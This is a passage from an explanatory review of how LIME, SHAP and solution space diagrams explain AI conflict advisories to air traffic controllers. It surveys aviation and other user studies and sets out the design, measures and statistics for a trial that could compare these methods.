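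MAHALO never tested the explanation they have in mind. Its displays described the advised solution but did not compare it with the controller's. For the controller who would have turned B left 14 degrees, such a comparison could show that a left turn of 6 degrees keeps the aircraft 5.9 NM apart and saves 2 NM of flying. The controller might still choose the wider turn, and with good reason if the wind is strong or the pilot is slow to respond. MAHALO's result is therefore evidence against adding a solution space diagram and a target distance to gain acceptance, but it does not show whether controllers would change their minds if the system explained why it advised its solution rather than theirs.

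## What users made of LIME and SHAP

No published trial appears to have asked controllers to judge conflict advisories explained with LIME or SHAP, or to have compared either method with a heat map or a solution space diagram on that task. Hamm's simulator study of SHAP markings comes closest, but its participants came from industry and science, so it is weak evidence of how working controllers would respond. Researchers expect the methods to help. Mehmeti and colleagues, for example, write that both give controllers insight into why a system recommends an action, but they did not test this with controllers.

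The rest of the evidence comes from people who were predicting delays, looking for fraud or sorting software problems. The aviation studies are closest to a controller's work but measured little, and the study with the best measurements included no controllers.

### Take-off delays in ARTIMATION

ARTIMATION could have filled this gap. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project chose two tasks, predicting delays and resolving conflicts, and at first considered LIME and SHAP for both. The final conflict tool used a genetic algorithm and the three displays that controllers tried in Toulouse.

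The delay tool used models that suit LIME and SHAP better, including random forests and a recurrent network. It learned from real data collected through Eurocontrol, and each prediction was a single number. The project's coordinator says in CORDIS's *Building trust in air traffic management AI* that the prototype predicted delays accurately 90 percent of the time, but does not say how many minutes off a prediction could be and still count as accurate.

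The project's researchers tried three post hoc methods, which explain a model after its training, on predictions of take-off delay and concluded that the methods imitated the models well. Controllers preferred a "user-centric" explanation and found it more usable. That result is mostly about presentation, since the same SHAP values could appear as twenty bars or as one sentence about a late incoming aircraft. A preference for the sentence wouldn't show that SHAP had calculated better numbers than LIME.

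These preferences probably came from a small group. CORDIS reports that nine people took part in an "offline" validation of the delay tool. If they were the controllers who gave these preferences, a five-to-four result would reverse with a change of mind by one of the five. The detailed results are in ARTIMATION's restricted validation report.

The claim that the methods imitate the models also needs qualifying. LIME's large errors in the earlier test on air traffic delays would matter in a tool that predicts minutes. SHAP matches the model closely by design, but Islam, Weber and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether a close match is an adequate measure of an explanation's quality.

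### Why a delay is easier to explain than a turn

Suppose a model predicts that a flight will leave 23 minutes late, when the average delay is 12 minutes. SHAP might add 9 minutes because the aircraft is arriving late from its previous flight, add 4 for the weather and subtract 2 because the runway is quiet. A controller who has just seen that aircraft land on time knows that the late-arrival input is out of date and can ask for a new prediction.

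This works because each input is a fact about one flight that the controller can recognise and check. The reasons are also valuable because the radar does not show whether the flight will be late.

A controller can use the predicted miss distance to check the result of a conflict advisory, and a bar labelled "relative bearing: +0.2" adds nothing to that check.

Predicting delays also allows more time than resolving conflicts, and mistakes are less serious. A tool can predict a delay well before take-off and update the prediction as new information arrives. A wrong prediction may disrupt the schedule, but a wrong turn can cause two aircraft to lose separation within minutes. A chart that someone planning departures can read quickly enough could therefore be far too slow for a controller resolving a conflict.

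### Predicting go-arounds

A go-around is a landing attempt that the pilot breaks off to climb away and try again. Predicting go-arounds is closer to conflict work because the controller has little time to prepare. The SafeOPS project developed a tool to predict them, and the project's *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence for ATM* include SHAP results for a whole model and for a single prediction.

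According to SafeOPS's *D3.2 Integrated Risk Framework*, controllers wanted to know the causes of a predicted go-around so that they could learn how the tool works, but they might have no time to look at them in heavy traffic. Similarly, some of the controllers interviewed about conflict advice thought explanations mattered more after live work than during it.

SafeOPS also warns that controllers could treat a forecast as exact, become too confident in it and give conflicting clearances. A SHAP chart might make this worse because it divides the predicted probability precisely among the inputs but doesn't show how often similar predictions are wrong.

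In eleven workshops between July 2021 and February 2022, the SafeOPS project assessed the tool and its display against design requirements to find safety and usability problems. A review like this can find a misleading label or a badly placed warning. To learn whether SHAP improves decisions, researchers would have to compare controllers' decisions with and without it.

### An experiment with eight versions of SHAP

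Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in another field. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, they asked 37 people to review cases that a model had scored for risk. The cases came from five datasets covering maternal health, income, two kinds of credit, and possible card fraud. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts. For every dataset, most of the reviewers said they had no knowledge of the field, although 25 of the 37 had experience with Shapley explanations.

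The screen showed the model's score and a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest SHAP values. Short sentences generated from those values, such as "Age value of 70 is high", appeared below the chart. Participants could also look up the raw data. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. They completed 3,735 reviews, an average of about 100 each.

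Some reviews came with no explanation, and the others came with one of eight versions of SHAP, in random order. The versions all had the same chart layout and differed only in what they substituted for absent inputs. A designer makes the same decision when choosing a reference case for A and B.

The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The clarity ratios compare each explanation with the average explanation, while the confidence and accuracy ratios compare it with no explanation. The last column shows how often the fast approximation used for the charts gave the same top input as a full Kernel SHAP calculation.

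| What replaced absent inputs | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy | Same top input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 90% |
| The average value | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 | 83% |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 86% |
| Values taken together from real cases | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 80% |
| Values taken separately from real cases | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 82% |
| Values from similar real cases | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 | 63% |
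| Values from cases altered to change the prediction | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 | 53% |
| Values from real cases with certain model outputs | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 | 90% |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the experiment doesn't rule out a useful improvement. For the version with the highest accuracy, the published standard error implies a 95 percent range of about 0.8 to 1.7 for the odds ratio. If people were right 80 percent of the time without an explanation, they could be right 76 to 87 percent of the time with this one.

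According to the paper's abstract, explanations "consistently" raised confidence, which is true only in the sense that all eight odds ratios are above 1. Three versions stand out in the results, those using the average value, similar cases and altered cases, and their effects are large enough to survive a correction for testing eight versions at once. If half of all decisions carried a "strong" rating without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to about 61 percent.

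Two of the three versions that raised confidence also had the least accurate charts. The researchers had trained a neural network to estimate the SHAP values so that it could produce explanations within milliseconds. The network's top input differed from that of the full calculation 37 percent of the time for the version based on similar cases and 47 percent of the time for the version based on altered cases. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the approximation as highly faithful overall, but it seems that people can gain confidence from a chart that often has the wrong input at the top.

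The clearest version isn't an obvious choice for conflict advice either, because it draws each missing value independently and so would produce many of the impossible traffic situations described earlier.

The usual technical checks also didn't show which explanations people found clear. One check removes the highest-ranked inputs and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Substituting zeros gave the best result on this check but the lowest rating for clarity. Designers still need these checks to find wrong numbers, but can't use them to predict how people will respond.

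A typical review also took about 16 percent longer when the chart used zeros and 11 percent longer when it used random values. The other versions made no clear difference to the typical time.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see higher confidence without higher accuracy as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. The risk is real, but higher confidence isn't direct evidence that people followed bad advice more often. Participants were much more likely to be wrong when the model's score was further from the truth. They may have trusted the score too much, or the same cases may have been hard for both them and the model. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare how often people rejected wrong scores with and without a chart.

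### What carries over to controllers

The warning about confidence applies best to air traffic control. Suppose a faulty network advises B to turn right 10 degrees, which would leave 2.4 NM between the aircraft. A bar chart might show that the network gave most weight to A's distance and closing speed. Those are sensible factors, so the chart could reassure the controller even though the turn is unsafe. If the controller said the chart was clear or made them more confident, that would not be evidence that it had helped.

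The effect sizes do not apply to controllers. Most participants were judging cases in a field they didn't know, while controllers have years of training and can compare an advisory with the traffic. That could protect them from a misleading chart, but it could also make the chart less useful, because an experienced controller already knows that distance and closing speed matter. Participants also worked through cases one at a time, with no other traffic that could become dangerous while they were reading.

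The five fraud analysts in the experiment were faster than the other participants on typical cases, but their accuracy and confidence did not clearly differ. Five people are too few to conclude that experts are as easily reassured as everyone else, so a team can't tell from this experiment whether controllers would resist the effect.

The experiment compared different SHAP charts with giving no explanation. It didn't test LIME, so it isn't evidence that SHAP is worse than LIME. It also didn't test a picture of the traffic or any other visual explanation, so it can't show whether a solution space diagram would have raised accuracy where the SHAP charts didn't.

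### Preferences between LIME and SHAP

In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning*, Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026) trained a model to find reports of flaws in a program's structure, such as a part that depends on outdated technology. LIME and SHAP highlighted the words that influenced each classification. Software experts considered both methods useful and generally preferred LIME because it was clearer and easier to use.

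SHAP can rate better on a different criterion, ambiguity. Sutoyo and colleagues cite earlier work in which SHAP's explanations of software reports were less ambiguous because SHAP could highlight parts of sentences, while LIME picked out single words. Neither preference shows which method helps people classify more reports correctly. The comparison also depends on the reports being text, where a highlighted phrase means something on its own. A conflict model's inputs are mostly numbers, and highlighting "480 knots" would not tell a controller why that speed favoured a left turn.

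### The best case for attribution

LIME and SHAP are most useful to people who want to understand the model itself. They work with any model, so a team can use them without redesigning its system, whereas a replay like Agent Mallard's requires a program that follows explicit rules.

LIME and SHAP can also reveal a fault that no picture of the traffic would show. Suppose a controller who preferred left turns worked most of the morning shifts, and a network trained on the recorded solutions. The network might learn to advise left turns in the morning. A solution space diagram would show each of those turns as safe, so controllers would have no reason to object. But if an engineer used SHAP to explain the difference between the scores for left and right turns in a thousand cases, the hour of the day could rank among the most influential inputs. The engineer could then change only the hour in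 the simulator and see whether the advice changed. This example is invented, but NASA's runway assistant did have the hour as an input.

Zuazo Angulo used SHAP for this kind of check in a student thesis on go-arounds. The best model was more than 80 percent accurate up to two minutes before a go-around, and SHAP showed that its decisions agreed with known causes. This agreement is reassuring, but a model can use sensible inputs and still combine them badly. The check is more informative when it finds a model relying on an input it shouldn't.

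An input can also be suspicious because it is too closely related to the result being predicted. In *A Fuzzy-Enhanced Explainable AI Framework for Flight Continuous Descent Operations Classification*, Noroozi, Sethunge and colleagues (2025) studied 1,094 flights approaching Doha to classify how closely each followed a smooth descent without levelling off, measured as the share of its route segments that met the standard. SHAP ranked the number of descent segments among the three strongest of 29 inputs. The ranking makes sense, but this input may overlap with the definition of the result. An engineer would have good reason to check whether the model could predict a descent in advance or relied partly on what had already happened.

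The same researchers object that SHAP values don't show the conditions under which a prediction would change, so they built a second classifier that uses the three strongest inputs and produces if-then rules. Operational users would find a rule such as "if the aircraft descends steadily and turns little, adherence is high" easier to discuss than three decimal numbers. But the rules describe the second classifier and may not match how the first one makes its predictions. If the rules classify flights well enough, the team could use them as the model and would no longer need SHAP.

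Controllers can also spot a wrong reason when a display shows it, as they did with Hawk's excessive caution in the study by Procter and colleagues. SHAP-based markings might work similarly if each one referred to a whole aircraft. But the participants in that study weren't managing traffic, so it supports using such markings for training and testing more than for live work.

Incident reviewers have time that controllers lack, and an attribution could be part of the documentation that controllers told Fennedy and colleagues they wanted. Suppose aircraft B followed an advisory to avoid A and then lost separation from a third aircraft, C. A low SHAP value for C would suggest that it had little influence on the network's advice, and the reviewer could test this in a simulator. This would require the operator to keep the exact version of the model, all its inputs at the time and the reference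 cases used for the explanation.

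## Running a trial that can tell the methods apart

To find out which explanation helps controllers most, researchers would have to give them the same advisories from the same model and change only the explanation. A basic trial needs four displays: the advisory alone, the advisory with a solution space diagram, the advisory with LIME values, and the advisory with SHAP values. All four should show the predicted miss distance, because otherwise one display could do better just because it includes that number.

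### Separating the method from its presentation

If a SHAP bar chart did worse than a solution space diagram, the cause could be SHAP's values or the need to look away from the traffic to read a chart. To separate these causes, researchers can show the same SHAP values both as a bar chart, with one bar per aircraft, and as rings around the aircraft on the radar, with thicker rings for larger values. Any difference in results between these two displays is due to presentation. Researchers can then draw LIME's values as rings too, so that any difference from the SHAP rings is due to the method.

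Presentation alone can strongly affect understanding. In studies with 818 non-experts, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) found that people understood a model better when the picture explicitly showed each input's contribution. If controllers have time for only four displays, LIME and SHAP should both be drawn on the radar screen, like the solution space diagram. A second trial can then compare rings with bars.

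Two further conditions would make the results easier to interpret. The first is a sham explanation that shows SHAP values from a different advisory. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used a chess-teaching assistant to argue that most explanations, even poor or incorrect ones, raise users' satisfaction. If controllers liked the sham rings as much as the real ones, we could learn nothing about SHAP from how much they liked the rings. Participants should know beforehand that some explanations may be wrong.

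The second condition is a solution space diagram with no advisory. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students chose uninhabited vehicles for missions, with and without recommendations. The recommendations made the students faster and more accurate, but worse at judging whether the rest of the displayed information was correct. This condition would show whether the diagram helps controllers judge advice or just helps them solve the conflict themselves.

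LIME and SHAP can lead controllers to different decisions only if their displays differ. Before the trial, researchers should compute both for every candidate advisory and check how often they rank different aircraft first. If they almost never do, the trial can't tell the methods apart, and researchers can use the one that needs less computation.

### Seeding wrong advisories

The trial must include some wrong advisories, and the researchers should define "wrong" in advance. For example, an advisory could count as wrong if it leads to a loss of separation with any aircraft within the next ten minutes of simulated flight. Advisories that are safe but clumsy belong in a separate category, since controllers can reasonably disagree about them.

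The wrong advisories have to be the model's own mistakes. If a researcher changed "left 10" to "right 10" by hand, SHAP would still explain why the model chose left 10. The team would have to run the model on many simulated encounters and collect its failures. If the model fails once in 100 runs, collecting five failures would take about 500 runs. A less well-trained version would produce them in fewer runs, but then all the advisories in the trial should come from that version.

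*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) offers a good model for the rest of the design. Its participants also chose between uninhabited vehicles, with advice that was correct 80 percent of the time. The fuller display showed how the system had calculated its scores, so an attentive person could see that the calculation had left something out. In a tenth of the cases with correct advice, the system made a similar error that was too small to change the advice. These decoys discouraged people from rejecting advice as soon as they noticed an error. A decoy for conflict advice would be a safe turn for which SHAP gives the most weight to an irrelevant aircraft.

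To produce enough data, the trial needs a fifth or a quarter of the advisories to be wrong, which is far more than a controller should meet in service. Controllers who see a mistake every few minutes will probably become more suspicious than they would be at work. Participants should know that the system is imperfect, but not how often it fails. The most promising displays then need a second, longer test in which mistakes are rare.

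### Traffic, training and order

A trial that gives controllers one conflict at a time can't show whether they would miss anything else. Continuous simulations already exist. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes one at ENAC that kept more than 15 aircraft in an en-route sector, with up to three conflicts at once, and made the automation malfunction in the last of three eight-minute phases. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, participants accepted aircraft and handed them off while the automation resolved conflicts.

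The drawback of continuous traffic is that controllers' decisions change it. If one controller turns B left and another makes it descend, they may face different conflicts ten minutes later and so receive different advisories. Periods of about ten minutes, each starting from the same recorded traffic, would limit this problem while leaving controllers plenty to do.

Controllers should get the same training time for each display, but equal time doesn't guarantee equal skill. *Augmented Visual Feedback* reports that several engineering students misunderstood the solution space diagram, although it consisted of only two circles, a red area and a line. A short test at the end of training would show who can read each display. Some controllers at Maastricht will have used a similar display at work, so the researchers should record this experience and analyse those controllers separately.

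Practice can also change the result. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display helped people tell right advice from wrong in the last of three blocks, but not in the first. A trial with one warm-up conflict per display could easily miss a benefit that takes an hour to appear.

The order of the displays has to vary, as it did in the ARTIMATION trial. With four displays, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each display once in every position and once directly after each of the others. Equal numbers of controllers should follow each order. The sets of traffic should also rotate, so that every advisory appears with every display but no controller sees the same advisory twice.

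Controllers will remember what an earlier display revealed about the model, whatever order the displays come in. A controller who learns from SHAP that the model tends to recommend left turns will still know it when using the solution-only display. Tests of understanding should therefore compare different controllers, each tested after using only their first display.

The trial should include both experts and students, with each group split evenly across the four orders. Students are easier to recruit but can't replace experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used novices. A trial needs about four times as many people to detect a difference in how a display affects experts and students as it needs to detect an overall effect of the same size.

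### What to measure

| Measure | What the researchers record |
|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | Share of right advisories that the controller accepts |
| Correct rejection | Share of wrong advisories that the controller rejects or makes safe |
| Time to decide | Seconds from the advisory to the controller's response |
| Missed events | Late hand-offs, and planted events that the controller notices late or never |
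| Prediction | Share of new cases in which the controller correctly predicts the system's advice |
| Workload | A rating from 1 to 10 during the traffic |
| Stated trust | Answers to the same questions after each display |

The first two measures have to stay separate, because a combined score can hide a drop in one of them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some saw only its overall advice. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photos and the specifications, each with an explanation. The fuller display raised the share of right advice that people accepted from 68 to 77 percent, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 44 to 35 percent. Overall accuracy still rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent, because most of the advice was right and people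 agreed with the AI more often.

Decision times need the same separation, because accepting a wrong advisory quickly is no gain. The trial should set no minimum viewing time, so that controllers can respond at once. To measure missed events, researchers could include an aircraft that climbs through its cleared level while the controller is reading an explanation. To measure workload, Tatasciore and colleagues used a rating developed for air traffic work, in which people had five seconds to choose a number after each task.

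Trust is the hardest of these measures to interpret. Kaufman and colleagues found that the better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, so lower trust can be a good sign, as it may have been with Hawk and Falcon.

In many studies, people also give their own answer before seeing the advice. Researchers can then also measure how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started out right resist wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step method in 20 of the 22 studies they examined. It suits controllers less well because it takes time and may commit them to a plan. Researchers could instead pause the simulator before a random fifth of the advisories and ask the controller how they would solve the conflict.

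### Rated and tested understanding

Asking controllers whether they understood the system is much easier than testing them, but their answers may be least reliable when the explanation is bad. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted line graphs into two classes. Highlighting on each graph was meant to show which part the AI had used. The highlighting was fully correct for one group and overlapped the true region by 85, 70 or 55 percent for the others. Everyone practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

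People's ratings of their own understanding were related to their prediction success only in the group given fully correct explanations. Ratings would therefore give a designer little warning that an explanation was misleading. Controllers can't see whether a SHAP chart is faithful to the network, so they could easily misjudge their own understanding in the same way.

A prediction test for conflict advice has to include cases in which the model doesn't advise the best turn. Otherwise, a controller can score highly by choosing the best turn and knowing nothing about the model. The imaginary algorithm described earlier, which always turned the second aircraft left, would be a good test case. A controller who understood it would predict a left turn even in the mirror-image encounter, where that turn is unsafe. The display should hide the attributions during the test, because a bar in favour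 of "left" would reveal the answer.

Prediction is also an incomplete test, because some people in the experiment by Baer and colleagues predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a second kind of test, in which the user changes an input to make the AI give a different answer. A controller could drag aircraft A across the screen until they expected the system to advise a right turn, and the researchers could then run the model to see whether it did.

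### Scoring 20 advisories

Suppose a controller receives 20 advisories, 15 of them correct, with each of three displays. The last two rows show a weighted total of the controller's mistakes, in which rejecting a correct advisory counts as 1.

| | Display X | Display Y | Display Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advisories accepted, of 15 | 14 | 12 | 15 |
| Wrong advisories accepted, of 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
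| Acceptance rate | 90% | 65% | 90% |
| Correct decisions, of 20 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Cost if a wrong acceptance counts as 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cost if a wrong acceptance counts as 10 | 41 | 13 | 30 |

X looks much better than Y on acceptance rate alone, but Y leads to one more correct decision. X and Z have the same acceptance rate, but Z is better on both kinds of advisory.

Controllers make more correct decisions with Z, but Y is the better display if a wrong acceptance is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless rejection. Since a wrong acceptance can lead to a loss of separation and a needless rejection usually wastes some time or fuel, Y is the safer choice here. The researchers should decide how much worse a wrong acceptance is before they see the data, or they could pick a ratio that favours the display they prefer.

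The share of wrong advisories matters just as much. Suppose only 10 in 1,000 are wrong, and the controller accepts right and wrong advisories at the same rates as before. X then leads to 66 needless rejections and 8 wrong acceptances, compared with 198 and 2 for Y. Y is now better only if a wrong acceptance does more than 22 times as much harm as a needless rejection. A loss of separation may well be that harmful, but a ranking from a trial with 25 percent wrong advice may not hold in live work.

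Signal detection theory separates how well someone tells right advice from wrong from how readily they accept advice of any kind. If H is the share of right advisories accepted and F the share of wrong ones accepted, the two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative c means a leaning towards acceptance. X has a d′ of 0.7 and a c of −1.2, while Y has a d′ of 1.7 and a c of 0. Y therefore makes the controller more discerning as well as more cautious.

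Accuracy alone can miss a change in this leaning. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of words contained a given theme. With an AI recommendation, people needed less evidence to say yes, but their overall accuracy didn't clearly change. Those who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was present, but they were no less prone to the shift. All the participants were members of the public, so the result is only a reason to check whether expert controllers shift too.

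Counting every rejection of a right advisory as a mistake is also harsh on Y, because the controller may replace the advisory with another safe clearance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for how often the final decision is right:

p·a + p(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − p)a·H

Let p be how often the person's own answer is right and a be how often the AI is right. With p = 0.9 and a = 0.75, the final decision is right 79 percent of the time with X and 91.5 percent with Y, assuming that H and F also hold when the controller's plan differs from the advisory. This gap is much wider than the difference of one correct decision in the table, so a trial should score both the controller's response to the advisory and the clearance the controller finally issues.

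### What a sample can detect

One controller's results wouldn't be enough to choose between X and Y. If the two displays had the same effect, a gap as large as four wrong acceptances to one would occur by chance about one time in five.

When each controller uses both displays, the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84) / √n

where n is the number of controllers. The first number corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and the second to 80 percent power, which means that four out of five such trials would detect a real effect of this size. The result is in standard deviations of the difference between a controller's two scores. For 21 people, as in the ARTIMATION trial, it is 0.61, and a correction for the small sample raises it to 0.64. Tatasciore and colleagues expected an effect of only 0.43 from their earlier work. They planned for at least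 73 people, which gave them 95 percent power.

The next table converts this into percentage points of correct rejection. It assumes that controllers reject about 60 percent of wrong advisories and that the display's true effect varies between controllers with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Controllers | 5 wrong advisories per display | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 21 points | 15 points | 12 points |
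| 42 | 14 points | 11 points | 8 points |
| 84 | 10 points | 7 points | 6 points |

A trial with 21 controllers and five wrong advisories per display would probably not detect an increase in correct rejection from 60 to 75 percent. Giving each controller 20 wrong advisories per display would help almost as much as recruiting four times as many controllers. But if a quarter of the advisories are wrong, each controller would see 320 advisories across four displays. At one every two minutes, that would take almost 11 hours, so each controller would have to come back on several days.

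Small samples are common in other fields too. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants, and only six listed sample size as a limitation.

### Multiple tests and pooling

Four displays make six pairs, so comparing every pair on seven measures takes 42 tests. Even if the displays had identical effects, about two of them would be significant at the 5 percent level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 88 percent.

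The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. This limits false positives but makes real effects harder to detect. With 21 controllers and only the six pairwise comparisons on one measure, the smallest detectable effect rises from 0.64 to about 0.8 standard deviations.

Pre-registration reduces the number of tests that need correcting for multiple comparisons. Before collecting data, the researchers publish their main measure, their main comparisons and their rules for excluding participants. For this trial, the main measure could be correct rejection, with each explanation compared only with the solution-only display, which leaves three tests. The plan should also limit how far correct acceptance may fall, so that a display doesn't count as better if it just makes controllers reject everything. Researchers can still report results on the other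 measures, but only as ideas to test in the next trial.

Mishra and colleagues pre-registered their experiment and reported the smallest overall effect it could reliably detect, 3.7 percentage points. They treated smaller, non-significant differences as limits on how large an effect might be, not as proof of no effect. Controller trials should do the same, because a trial with 21 people could find "no significant difference" between LIME and SHAP even when there is a difference that matters.

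A large trial would probably need several control centres, since few can spare 84 controllers. All the centres would have to use the same model, advisories, interface and scoring. MAHALO tested controllers in two countries, but Westin and colleagues analysed the groups separately because the advisories and the ways of responding to them differed. A fictional sector would help, since controllers at every centre would be equally new to it.

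If centres run separate trials, researchers can combine the results by giving more weight to the more precise ones. Tatasciore and colleagues did this for six of their experiments with uninhabited vehicles. The two newest had shown no significant overall gain from the fuller display in how well participants told right advice from wrong, but the six together did. Participants accepted more of the right advice but did not clearly improve at rejecting wrong advice. The researchers included the disappointing experiments as well as the successful ones. Centres testing explanations for controllers would need to agree to do the same before they started.
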